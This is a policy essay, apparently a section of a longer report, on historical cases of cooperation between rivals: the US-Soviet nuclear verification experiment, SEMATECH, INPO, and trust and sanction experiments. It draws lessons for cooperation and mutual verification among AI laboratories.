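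Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project, conclude that private organisations can influence the international climate and achieve things that politicians cannot. The stations did show that Moscow would accept American instruments close to its test site. They had less influence on the White House, which rejected a proposal from members of Congress for twelve more stations run by the US Geological Survey, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from the Soviet Union.

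### Two explosions, measured by both sides

Official talks on verification began in Geneva in 1986 and produced nothing for more than a year. Washington insisted on CORRTEX and Moscow preferred seismic measurements. In December 1987 the two foreign ministers agreed to an experiment that allowed either method, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. (Both delegations later remembered the experiment as their own idea.)

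To use CORRTEX, a crew drills a second hole about ten metres from the one holding the weapon and lowers a cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how quickly it shortens. A more powerful explosion sends out a faster shock wave. The scientists also have to know the properties of the rock and the exact distance between weapon and cable, so they need help from the country conducting the test. An error of one metre in that distance can change the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons.

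In January 1988, twenty Americans flew to Semipalatinsk and became the first Americans to visit a Soviet nuclear test site. Armed guards surrounded their hotel and at first stopped them 50 yards short of how far they were allowed to walk. The American ambassador and the Soviet commander settled the matter. Later that month a Soviet delegation visited Nevada, where their hosts raised the Soviet flag and showed them a trailer of CORRTEX instruments. Dated photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show the US Air Force loading a 50-tonne drilling rig and, by July, another 59 tonnes of CORRTEX equipment for Kazakhstan.

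The scientists worried that their theoretical models might give different yields for the same explosion. In July they compared measurements of how shock waves travelled through the rock and found close agreement. On 17 August the Americans set off an explosion called Kearsarge in Nevada, and on 14 September the Soviets set off one called Shagan at Semipalatinsk. Both sides measured each explosion, and Don Eilers, a Los Alamos scientist who had worked on CORRTEX since 1975, told the round table that the two sides' results agreed well each time.

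Outsiders could not check this, because the American government refused to release the data. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had put Kearsarge at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that America's preferred method had shown an American violation, while distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit. The readings are compatible, because a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3 could measure a 140-kiloton explosion as anything from 108 to 182 kilotons. Neither government treated the result as a violation. A few years earlier, a similar reading from a Soviet test would probably have led to another complaint in Geneva.

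Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the 1974 *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* on 1 June 1990. It gave each country the right to inspect the other's test site for tests above 35 kilotons and to measure tests above 50 kilotons, either at the site or from seismic stations inside the testing country. If a country planned too few tests of that size, the other could measure some of its smaller ones for practice. The US Senate consented unanimously in September, and the treaty came into force on 11 December.

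Soviet scientists later monitored two American tests by Ifft's count, or three by Eilers's. The Americans never used their new rights to monitor a Soviet test, because the last one was in October 1990.

### Keeping weapon secrets out of the cables

A cable ten metres from a nuclear weapon can pick up signals that reveal how the weapon works as well as how powerful it is. The 1988 agreement dealt with this partly by restricting the instruments. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, nevertheless shipped two oscilloscopes to Nevada that were fast enough to record classified information about the American device. Eilers thought Mikhailov only wanted to show the Americans, who had nothing comparable, how good Soviet technology was.

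For routine use, scientists from both countries then designed "anti-intrusiveness devices", which stopped the cables from picking up classified signals. They had to design the devices together because each side knew best which signals might reveal secrets about its own weapons, and the other side had to be satisfied that the yield measurement was still accurate. Mikhailov, by then a deputy minister, spent three days in October 1990 negotiating the details in person.

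After two years of friendly technical work, American senators still worried about Soviet spying. Presenting his intelligence committee's findings, Boren (1990) warned that Soviet inspectors might use their visits to collect secrets. The committee considered several protections essential, including the devices, constant escorts, and the right to examine the inspectors' equipment and search their luggage.

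The new measures let the two countries check the most important claim without such trust. Boren's committee concluded that small Soviet violations of the limit might still go undetected, but that a large one would be slow, risky and expensive. One method of hiding a 300-kiloton test, for instance, would require secretly digging an underground cavity, which would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

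### From test sites to nuclear materials

On the day of the Nevada explosion, Mikhailov said the experiment's main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. He had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets. Eilers remembered him saying that choosing targets would be much harder now that he could "place faces at those targets".

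In October 1990 Mikhailov invited Eilers and other Americans to Arzamas-16, the secret city where Soviet scientists had designed their first atomic bomb. He had lobbied Gorbachev's deputy for permission and asked for no visit in return. The invitation was probably the best evidence of goodwill from the Soviet scientists in these years, because the experiment did not require it and it exposed a place they had hidden for four decades. They also had practical motives, since funding for weapons research was shrinking and working with Los Alamos would help them win support from their own government.

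Mikhailov later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, responsible for about a million workers. Joint technical work rarely leads to such a direct connection with decision-makers. The equivalent at an AI company would be a researcher who ran the 2025 cross-evaluation becoming chief executive.

The American government was slower to respond. Los Alamos sent Washington a plan for joint research in December 1990 and got no reply for about nine months. A year later, with the Soviet Union collapsing, the energy secretary, James Watkins, asked the directors of the American weapons laboratories how to stop Soviet weapons scientists from taking their knowledge to countries such as Iran or Iraq. Hecker suggested asking the Soviet laboratory directors. By the end of February 1992, the two countries' laboratory directors had visited each other.

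The first contracts, signed that October, covered basic physics. Los Alamos agreed to pay $100,000 for a test of a Russian pulsed-power generator and another $100,000 for five smaller generators, but would pay nothing until the Russians delivered. Scientists from both countries carried out the first joint experiment at Arzamas-16 in September 1993. In 1994 the laboratories moved on to securing and accounting for nuclear material. By 1996 that programme had grown from $2 million to $45 million and from one Russian institute to eight.

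The Russians' trust had limits. In June 1992 Vladimir Belugin, the director of Arzamas-16, told visitors from Los Alamos that he was tired of American promises and would not invite them back unless the meeting produced something substantial. He and his colleagues were also unenthusiastic about an international centre meant to employ former weapons scientists, and told Hecker that on sensitive matters they would rather deal with the Americans than with a wider group of countries. Hecker took this as a sign of trust. It may have been, but the Russians also risked less by talking to the Americans, who already knew how to build hydrogen bombs. A similar argument applies to some AI hazards. A laboratory that finds a way of getting a model to help with biological weapons might reasonably prefer telling a rival with equally capable models to telling a large group of outsiders.

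### What the participants claim, and how the work ended

Hecker edited *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), the fullest account of this cooperation. In its epilogue, he writes that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true. Nobody stole or sold a nuclear weapon, little nuclear material went missing, and few scientists took their expertise abroad. He adds that the scientists built a "reservoir of trust and good will".

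Most of the evidence for this success comes from participants. Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate*, a review of the book, notes that Hecker was central to the events the book describes, and Los Alamos published the 1996 round table. People who had found the work pointless or disliked their counterparts were less likely to contribute to these accounts. Nobody seems to have measured trust before the first visits, and nobody knows how much material would have gone missing without the laboratories' work. Russian officials had their own reasons to guard their plutonium, and other American programmes were helping them. The participants' claim that they trusted each other is still believable, because both sides opened secret sites and expanded the work over several years, but it is harder to be confident that trust kept the weapons safe.

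The cooperation declined as the governments' priorities diverged. By Hecker's account, Washington wanted to continue work on security but held back on science and nuclear energy, while Moscow wanted the science and had lost interest in joint security work at its own sites, and each treated what the other wanted as a favour. After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, both governments refused to let their weapons scientists meet or attend each other's conferences. Hecker believed in 2016 that the goodwill between the scientists still existed but needed attention. Ten years later, many of those scientists must have retired or died, and younger ones have had few chances to meet.

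### Politics, measurement and friendship

Political decisions explain when the cooperation started and stopped. In 1990 and 1991 the scientists were already friends and had a plan, but little happened until the Soviet collapse gave Washington a reason to act. The work stopped in 2014 even though they had far more experience of each other by then. Joe Pilat of Los Alamos cautioned at the round table against "reading the future back into the past", and doubted that Soviet scientists had much freedom before 1991. His colleague Paul White gave what seems the best account of the friendships, which is that they did not change government policy but made it possible to act on changes when they came.

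Politics also played a large part in the treaty. The foreign ministers had ordered the experiment, Gorbachev was willing to accept inspectors, and Reagan wanted ratification. Even the choice of CORRTEX was partly political. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic measurements would be about as accurate. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan administration exaggerated the problems of seismic methods to delay a complete ban on testing. CORRTEX could not help police such a ban, because it requires a cable buried near the explosion, which inspectors could not install for a secret test. Paine was hardly neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which ran the seismic stations. But his article also quotes Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a ban and wrote that some people in government regarded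 CORRTEX's limitations "as virtues".

The treaty also required little sacrifice. Its limit took effect almost two years after signing, and American officials assumed that the Soviets had used the time to test large warheads, as the United States had. An agreed slowdown in AI would require a laboratory to give up much more.

The joint measurements made a smaller contribution, giving both governments a method whose errors they understood and the Senate firmer evidence than diplomats' assurances. A shared standard and the right to check seem to have mattered more to the treaty than friendship, which did more for the later work on nuclear materials.

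### Measuring a rival's AI in the same way

amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, cites the Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration for ways to check agreements on the pace of AI development. The closest parallel so far is the test in which AVERI questioned a Google model inside a secure enclave without seeing its weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses using the same kind of hardware when countries evaluate each other's models. The enclave would serve the same purpose as the anti-intrusiveness devices, although the same work warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that data centre inspections carry a different risk, because the visitors could learn about a rival's hardware and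 its weaknesses.

Unlike the scientists of 1988, who were testing their measuring methods, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models in 2025. OpenAI's automated grader misjudged Claude much as the Nevada formula had misjudged explosions in Kazakhstan. In a closer equivalent of the 1988 experiment, both companies would run both sets of tests on one older model from each, since older models would reveal few secrets, and then work out together why their scores differed. They would then know how far to trust each other's later results, which they could not learn from another exchange of separate reports.

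AI laboratories would still lack a unit of measurement as simple as the kiloton. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. Two companies could agree on how much computing power a training run had used and still disagree about whether the resulting model was safe. Computing power would still be a sensible place to start. AI development is also easier to conceal. A large nuclear explosion shakes seismometers around the world, whereas a developer may hide or disperse its data centres, and testing its public products would miss anything it had not released, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes.

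Commercial competition is the other big difference. Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 did not compete for customers, so neither could lose buyers to the other over an embarrassing measurement. They did not compete for staff either, and the American government was paying Russian physicists partly so that they would stay where they were. An AI company that sends its best safety researchers to work with a rival for three months also introduces them to a possible employer, and if the two companies promised not to hire each other's people, they could be breaking antitrust law.

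## Industry bodies for chipmakers and nuclear plant operators

Unlike the weapons laboratories, American chipmakers competed for the same customers, yet they put their engineers to work in one organisation. Fourteen of them formed SEMATECH in 1987 and 1988 to improve US semiconductor manufacturing. American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, which sends staff from one company to inspect another's plant. SEMATECH ran for more than 25 years and INPO still exists, so both offer some evidence on whether technical cooperation lasts and whether it extends to company executives.

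### What the chipmakers would not share

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips, and the Pentagon feared becoming dependent on foreign suppliers. Flamm and Wang recount in *SEMATECH Revisited* that the Pentagon agreed to pay half of the consortium's planned budget of $200 million a year. Only American companies could join, and SEMATECH turned away the Japanese chipmaker NEC in 1988.

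SEMATECH's founders meant to develop better manufacturing processes together at a shared factory in Austin, Texas. A process is the sequence of a hundred or more steps that turns a silicon wafer into working chips. A company with a better process than its rivals makes cheaper chips, so members were asking each other to share one of their most valuable secrets. William Spencer, who later ran SEMATECH, recalled in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* that one engineer's employer had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that members spent far more on their own process research than SEMATECH did and would not send it their best engineers.

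In its second year, SEMATECH largely gave up on joint process research. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) attributes the change mainly to members' reluctance to share the processes their market success depended on. SEMATECH turned to projects with the companies that supplied all its members with equipment and materials. A more reliable etching machine helped every member, and working on it did not require Intel to disclose how it planned to use the machine.

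The suppliers then began to worry about their own secrets, because they competed with each other too. SEMATECH moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' sites, and the suppliers generally kept the rights to the results.

SEMATECH's members found that they had been keeping some of the same secrets from each other. SEMATECH had to equip its factory with machines that its members already used, and each member knew ways round the machines' faults. William Bandy, who managed the project for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Benzmiller (2011), in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*, that the members at first offered only "veiled" solutions because each thought its own was proprietary. Most of them had arrived at much the same solution. This is one official's recollection more than twenty years later, but it is plausible, because companies that never discuss their solutions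 can't find out that they match.

AI laboratories may also be keeping some safety methods secret from rivals that already use them. They could check without revealing their methods to one another by giving an independent body sealed descriptions of, say, how they filter dangerous requests. The body would tell them only where the descriptions matched. Laboratories could then openly discuss any method that several of them already used, while revealing little to competitors.

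SEMATECH also uncovered disagreements inside its member companies. Obi Oberai of IBM interviewed chipmakers and suppliers about why they got on so badly. He found that the chipmakers' production managers wanted reliable machines, while their purchasing managers, who controlled the money, wanted cheap ones. A supplier that dealt with both could reasonably conclude that its customer didn't mean what it said. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with OpenAI's safety researchers and product engineers in 2025.

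### How members began to contribute

In *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry* (1995), Larry Browning, Janice Beyer and Judy Shetler used interviews, observation and documents to study how cooperation grew at SEMATECH. They describe early confusion about the organisation's purpose, followed by what they call a moral community, in which people and companies contributed to the industry without expecting immediate or specific repayment. Formal procedures came later and built on those habits.

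Prominent members seem to have set the standard by contributing early. IBM and AT&T donated proven production processes. Robert Noyce, a co-inventor of the integrated circuit and a founder of Intel, came out of retirement in July 1988 to run SEMATECH when nobody else could be found. His egalitarian style caused some chaos among the managers at first but encouraged people to experiment, according to MIT Technology Review (2011). By the mid-1990s Fitch, an IBM engineer on loan to SEMATECH, could write in *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control* that the members of his task force freely contributed technical information and described their own companies' problems. However, he was describing his own project, and the companies had less to hide about contamination.

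Norms mattered because money was the easy part of a member's contribution. Flamm and Wang calculate when joining a research consortium is worthwhile. If *N* members split the cost of joint research equally, each pays 1/*N* of every dollar spent, so a member gains if a dollar of joint research is worth more to it than that. With 14 members the threshold is about 7 cents, or under 4 cents if the government pays half. A company could then think joint research was a fifteenth as useful as its own and still gain, so paying its dues showed little trust. But no contract could make it send good engineers or let them talk openly, and a member that sent mediocre ones and told them only to listen would have received nearly the same benefits.

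IBM's gift may also have been less of a sacrifice than it looked. Flamm and Wang cite John Horrigan's study of how share prices reacted to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Shares in members that built computers and other systems as well as chips gained noticeably, while shares in specialist chipmakers such as Intel gained little. The two donors, IBM and AT&T, were both in the first group, and a rival judging IBM's goodwill by its gift should have taken that into account.

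Fear of Japan also helped. In *Transforming an industry in crisis*, Beyer and Browning (1999) describe how industry leaders presented the future as a struggle for survival against an unprincipled adversary. The American laboratories' exchange on Chinese distillation has a similar basis. But SEMATECH did not depend on a foreign opponent for long. In 1995 it decided to work with foreign companies. By 1999, when it became International SEMATECH with five foreign members out of 13, its members had a new reason to cooperate.

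### From silicon wafers to common standards

That reason was the cost of moving from 200-millimetre silicon wafers to 300-millimetre ones, which each yield more chips. Intel and then IBM had led earlier changes of wafer size. Each paid for test wafers and subsidised new machines, and executives at both told Ham and colleagues that being first had cost more than it was worth. Developing tools for the new size was likely to cost more than $10 billion, about ten times the cost of the previous change.

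In late 1995 SEMATECH set up a subsidiary for the purpose with 13 members, including Samsung of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan. Each paid roughly $2 million for the first 18 months, and engineers on loan from the members filled about 90% of the technical posts. The members and a parallel group of ten Japanese companies agreed on standards before anyone built the equipment, which the industry had never managed. Chipmakers had used ten incompatible systems for carrying 200-millimetre wafers around a factory, but they settled on two for the new wafers.

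Ham and colleagues suggest that the American companies' years of running joint projects may have made this easier to start. If so, the original programme had a lasting effect, though that effect need not have been trust. Once most of the industry has settled on a wafer carrier, a company that chooses a different one has trouble buying machines, so it follows the standard out of self-interest.

Common standards for suppliers may be the part of SEMATECH that AI laboratories could copy most directly. After the security incidents of July 2026, for example, they could write one specification for isolating dangerous tests and require every outside company that helps run these tests to meet it. The laboratories could do this without revealing how they train their models.

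Some chipmakers did not think SEMATECH served them well, and three of its 14 members, Micron, LSI Logic and Harris, left. Benzmiller's chronology puts the departures in 1990, but Flamm and Wang date them to 1992, and Ham and colleagues also give 1992 for Micron. Benzmiller argues that smaller producers had little say over the research. Some of them made specialised chips, while SEMATECH at first concentrated on the standard memory chips that mattered to its largest members. T.J. Rodgers, whose company Cypress Semiconductor never joined, called SEMATECH an "exclusive country club", according to MIT Technology Review.

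The government also had little influence, even though it paid for half of SEMATECH. DARPA and several official reviews urged SEMATECH to work on specialised chips and on X-ray lithography, a possible successor to printing circuits with visible or ultraviolet light. Benzmiller concludes that neither became a substantial part of its research. A joint AI safety body funded by three or four large laboratories would probably also study whatever those laboratories found useful, whether or not it was the most dangerous problem.

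### The disputed economic effect

American chipmakers had regained the lead in the world market by the mid-1990s, and SEMATECH's supporters gave it much of the credit. Spencer claimed only that it had played a role, and listed tariffs, exchange rates, trade barriers and changes in technology among the other causes. A SEMATECH strategist later put members' return on their investment at 540% a year (Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH’s collaborative model*), but this was SEMATECH's estimate of its own value, made while it was recommending its methods to other industries.

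Executives of the member companies gave a more modest account of SEMATECH's benefits when GAO, the audit office of Congress, interviewed them in 1991. All of them named useful technology or know-how they had gained, and they particularly praised the practice of lending researchers and managers to SEMATECH for about two years. They also noted that its projects with the two main American makers of lithography equipment were behind schedule.

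The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that membership slightly reduced research spending as a share of sales. That could be good news, because companies that share results don't have to pay for the same research several times. Flamm and Wang later obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published figures, including one estimate that was printed a hundred times too large. When they corrected the errors and added more companies and years, the estimates still suggested somewhat lower spending, but they varied too much between versions of the analysis to support many firm conclusions.

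They put more weight on what the members did when the subsidy ended in 1996. The companies kept SEMATECH going and paid more than they had before, which is good evidence that they found it worth the money. But it doesn't show whether they trusted each other, because a company could value the wafer standards and still tell its engineers to keep quiet about its processes.

SEMATECH is therefore a better precedent for some AI projects than for others. According to a summary of a National Science Foundation grant, published by Grantome, most of its research had a horizon of one to three years and involved suppliers, which makes it a poor model for long-term research shared between direct competitors. Joint work on test environments or computer security would resemble what SEMATECH did, but joint research on aligning more capable models might be closer to the work it abandoned in its second year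 if the methods also made the models better products.

### Inspections by other nuclear operators

The nuclear operators founded INPO because a safety warning had not reached a plant that needed it. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the crew misread what was happening and cut off emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. An engineer at the company that built the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake could be disastrous elsewhere, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same company. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open there too, the crew made a similar mistake, and about half the core melted.

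By December the industry had set up INPO, and every company that ran an American nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees carried out well over a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of what followed. He describes safety before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

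INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years, and an inspection takes about two weeks. The team has around 15 to 20 people, including engineers and managers on loan from other operators. They watch crews in the control room, follow maintenance jobs from start to finish, read records and question staff, then compare what they found with INPO's written standards. They present their findings to the company's senior executives, who must reply with a plan for fixing the faults. The next inspection team checks whether the company has fixed them.

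INPO also gives each plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but it has disclosed them to the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting. The head of a badly run plant therefore had to face peers who knew the plant was badly run and a danger to their own businesses. AI companies have nothing similar. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, their chief executives did not have to answer for the results in front of each other.

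Secrecy encourages plant staff to talk openly, since their remarks to inspectors will not be made public, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the inspectors were too lenient. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for INPO reports that the industry had voluntarily given to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. Publishing the ratings several years later might have been a reasonable compromise.

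Nuclear plant operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which has required INPO membership for cover and taken INPO's ratings into account when setting premiums. Each operator therefore helps to pay for damage at the others' plants and has a direct financial reason to want them well run. Leading AI laboratories could set up a similar fund to compensate victims of accidents caused by their models, with higher contributions from companies that did badly in inspections.

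The insurance and the ratings give the operators assurance about each other, but a company also needs trust to let outside engineers walk through its control room and ask its staff what goes wrong. Rees also argues that the operators developed a shared industrial morality, and their willingness to accept such visits for decades fits that argument. But nobody seems to have measured whether operators trusted each other more after a few rounds of inspections.

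### Pressure on the owner of Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania severely tested these methods. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant repeatedly in the early and mid-1980s, and INPO raised its concerns with the company's senior managers, who changed little. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

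In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, went much further. He wrote to the company's leaders that their approach to running nuclear plants had not really changed and probably would not, and that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the country. The letter became public. Within a few months the company's president had resigned and its chairman had retired early. The plant did not restart until 1989.

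INPO is one of the few industry bodies that have helped to remove the heads of a member company. But it had known about the problems for years, and private criticism had not solved them. Its pressure worked only after the NRC had closed the plant and the company was losing money every day. This weakens the case for AI laboratories regulating each other, because under the present voluntary arrangements an industry body that found a serious fault at a member laboratory would have no equivalent regulator behind it.

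Safety improved across the industry in these years. Emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies had learned that frequent shutdowns lost them money.

### What happened when operators began to compete

When INPO started, most of its members did not compete for customers. A household in Philadelphia could not buy electricity from a company in Chicago, and state regulators set the prices. An operator could therefore share a safety lesson without losing sales.

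A serious accident at one AI laboratory would hurt its rivals, but it could also send them customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival would lose 10 units from new restrictions and public anger but gain 4 from customers leaving the first laboratory. Preventing the accident would then be worth 6 to the rival. A nuclear operator in the same position had no customers to gain, so prevention was worth the full 10. If the customers were worth more than 10, a laboratory that cared only about money would prefer the accident to happen. This is most likely with smaller accidents, because they embarrass one company without provoking new laws for everyone.

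From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers that depended on those markets for revenue. Some officials feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Economist Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. Safety did not deteriorate at the sold reactors, and on some measures it improved. In 2012, Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that competition and consolidated ownership were associated with a rise of about 10% in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down.

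INPO survived the arrival of competition between power stations, and its inspections continued. This is only moderately encouraging for AI laboratories. INPO already had nearly twenty years of established practice and the support of an insurer and a regulator when competition arrived, whereas AI laboratories were competing hard before they began to cooperate. Competition between power stations is also milder, because they all sell the same electricity and buyers do not choose between them on their reputation for safety.

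Inspections also miss things. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose lesson from 1977 had not reached the people who needed it, discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Ohio had opened its electricity market to competition a year earlier, and the owner had resisted shutting the plant for an inspection. But competition cannot explain why nobody had caught the problem sooner, because the corrosion had been going on for years.

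Hausman measured safety, not openness, and operators might have kept their plants safe while telling competitors less. INPO could settle this by comparing how many problems operators reported to it, and in how much detail, before and after their states opened their markets to competition. The comparison would be useful because it would cover real companies that began to compete while already sharing warnings.

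| | SEMATECH | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 14 chipmakers at first, mostly engineers on loan | All American nuclear operators, from inspectors to chief executives |
| Competition between members | Direct, for the same customers | Little until the late 1990s |
| What members exposed | Equipment problems, some donated processes | Faults in their own plants |
| What held members to it | Benefits of staying, norms of contribution | Insurance, peer pressure, a regulator |
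| Whether anyone measured trust | No | No |

### From trust between people to trust between companies

An engineer who returns from two years in Austin may trust former colleagues at other companies even if the engineer's employer trusts those companies no more than before. Researchers on business relationships have tried to measure trust between individuals and trust between organisations separately. Zaheer and Harris (2006) define trust between organisations as the extent to which members of one organisation share a trusting attitude towards another. On that definition, a laboratory does not trust a rival just because a few of its own safety researchers do.

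Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone (1998) surveyed 107 relationships between buyers and suppliers in the electrical equipment industry. They distinguished a purchasing manager's trust in a contact person at the supplier from the buying company's trust in the supplier as a whole, and estimated how each was related to ease of negotiation, conflict and the relationship's performance. The two kinds of trust tended to occur together, but trust in the company was the one mainly associated with easier negotiation and less conflict. Trust between individuals had little direct influence, although it may have helped by making people more willing to trust the other company.

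This weakens the hope that friendships between safety researchers will change what their companies do, though the evidence is indirect. The researchers surveyed the relationships only once, so they could not observe personal trust turning into trust between companies, and good dealings may have produced the trust rather than resulted from it. Also, a buyer and a supplier both gain when the product sells well, while two AI laboratories often compete for the same sale.

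Research on repeated alliances comes closer to following companies over time. *Does Familiarity Breed Trust* (Gulati, 1995) examined how companies in several industries organised the alliances they formed between 1970 and 1989. In some alliances, the partners took a shared ownership stake, which gave each a reason not to harm the joint business. Others relied on a contract alone. Companies that had worked together before were less likely to use shared ownership, which Gulati took as a sign that familiarity had produced trust and made that protection less necessary.

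Former partners may have dropped the protection for other reasons, such as having learned to write better contracts or having chosen less risky projects. The companies that formed a second alliance were also mostly those whose first had gone tolerably well, so the pattern does not mean that an alliance between any two companies would build trust. Similarly, if OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models again under looser terms, it would be a promising sign, but any judgment about whether joint work builds trust would also have to count the pairs of laboratories that never tried again.

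Familiarity may also take a long time to build trust. Gulati and Sytch (2008) studied the suppliers of two American carmakers and found that a shared history made little difference to trust in the early years and raised it only later. A joint project between laboratories that lasted one summer, like the tests of 2025, would fall well inside that early period. A lack of visible change after a year would therefore not show that joint work had failed.

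Direct competition makes such partnerships less likely to last that long. In a 1996 article, *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, Park and Russo studied joint ventures in the electronics industry. They used event history analysis, which estimates how a surviving venture's chance of failing in each period depends on its characteristics. Ventures whose partners also competed outside the venture were significantly more likely to fail. Even a moderate difference in annual failure rates adds up over several years. If, for example, 10% of ventures between non-competitors and 15% of those between competitors failed each year, 59% of the first group and 44% of the second would still be running after five years.

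Competing partners have a reason to pull out early, since each can use what it has learned against the other. SEMATECH largely avoided this by shifting to work that gave no member an advantage over the others. Unlike a safety project, a joint venture is usually meant to make money. A venture that ends has not always failed, since the partners may have finished what they set out to do.

*Competition and Cooperation*, a 2008 review by Paul Ingram and Lori Yue, concludes that existing theories of business give too little guidance on when companies in the same market will compete and when they will cooperate. The review adds that cooperation between competitors can help or harm society depending on the circumstances, but that these theories have encouraged people to regard it as illegitimate. American executives taught that view may hesitate to join a safety project with rivals even where antitrust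 law would allow it.

SEMATECH and INPO had different ways of passing what individuals gained on to their companies. SEMATECH relied on engineers returning to their employers after a rotation. Its Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) expected them to bring back technical and practical knowledge, and Ham and colleagues report that the later wafer project copied the system. Spencer warned that it worked only if employers rewarded the returning engineers. Companies that sent good people and then failed to promote them tended to lose them to competitors. A safety researcher who returns from a joint project to the same job and salary is in no position to change the company's view of a rival, and may soon leave to work for that rival.

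INPO took its ratings directly to the chief executives, who had to hear them in front of one another. This method seems more reliable because it does not depend on a junior employee's career. Laboratories could combine the two methods by lending people who are already senior enough to advise on releases and having the chief executives meet to discuss the results of each round of joint tests.

They could also borrow the questions that Zaheer and colleagues asked. Before and after a joint project, staff could rate separately how much they would rely on their counterparts and on their counterparts' company. Managers who had never met anyone from the other side could also rate the company. If only the ratings of counterparts rose, the project would have produced some useful friendships, but the laboratories would know not to base a promise about releases on them.

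## Cooperation under compulsion and cases where it backfired

American nuclear operators need INPO membership for their insurance, so an operator that welcomes inspectors may care about safety or may just want to stay insured. The same doubt arises whenever someone has to cooperate. Psychologists and economists have studied this problem by making people cooperate in simple games and then removing whatever compelled them.

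### When a contract or penalty ends

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan published the best-known of these experiments in 2002. As Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes it, one player received $8 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing the money tripled it to $24, and the partner could then split it equally or keep $20 and return $4. A player interested only in money would pass the $8 if an equal split was more likely than not.

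Some players learned that their partner had chosen a binding contract, and all of them passed the money. After two rounds they learned that the partner had rejected the contract, and only about 40% passed the money. Among players who never had contracts, about 86% passed the money at the start, and their trust did not fall in the third round.

Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that players with a contract credited it for their partner's good behaviour, and so learned little about the partner. This explanation fits the results, but a partner who suddenly rejects a contract also seems to be planning something. The drop might have been smaller if the contract had expired. Similarly, OpenAI would have more reason to worry if Anthropic refused to renew a testing agreement than if the agreement expired on a date both had accepted.

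*Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder et al., 2006) reported three experiments with penalties for people who did not cooperate with their group. After the researchers removed the penalty, participants who had experienced it trusted their fellow members less than participants who never had. This is better evidence that the penalty itself reduced trust, because no partner had rejected anything. The penalty also reduced cooperation where trust was already high. Penalties may therefore do less harm between suspicious rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic than between friends.

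People who get used to penalties may also want to keep them. *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2005) found that people who already had a penalty system strongly supported it, whatever they heard about how well the group was doing, and were more pessimistic about what the group could achieve. A temporary law that made AI laboratories share warnings could become permanent for the same reason, even if the laboratories would have kept sharing without it.

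How an authority explains the end of a penalty seems to matter. *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions* (Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments in which 2,823 participants decided how many tokens to put into a common pool. In one experiment, the researchers picked a member of each group at random and fined that person 1.6 tokens for every token held back. They abolished the fine before the second round. They told some participants that this was because they trusted most people to contribute enough, told others that they did not trust them, and gave the rest no reason.

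Across the main experiments, people who heard the message of trust contributed about 25% more than people who heard no reason. They also said they trusted the other players more. Hearing that the researchers distrusted them made little difference, perhaps because people already expected others to stop contributing once the fine was gone.

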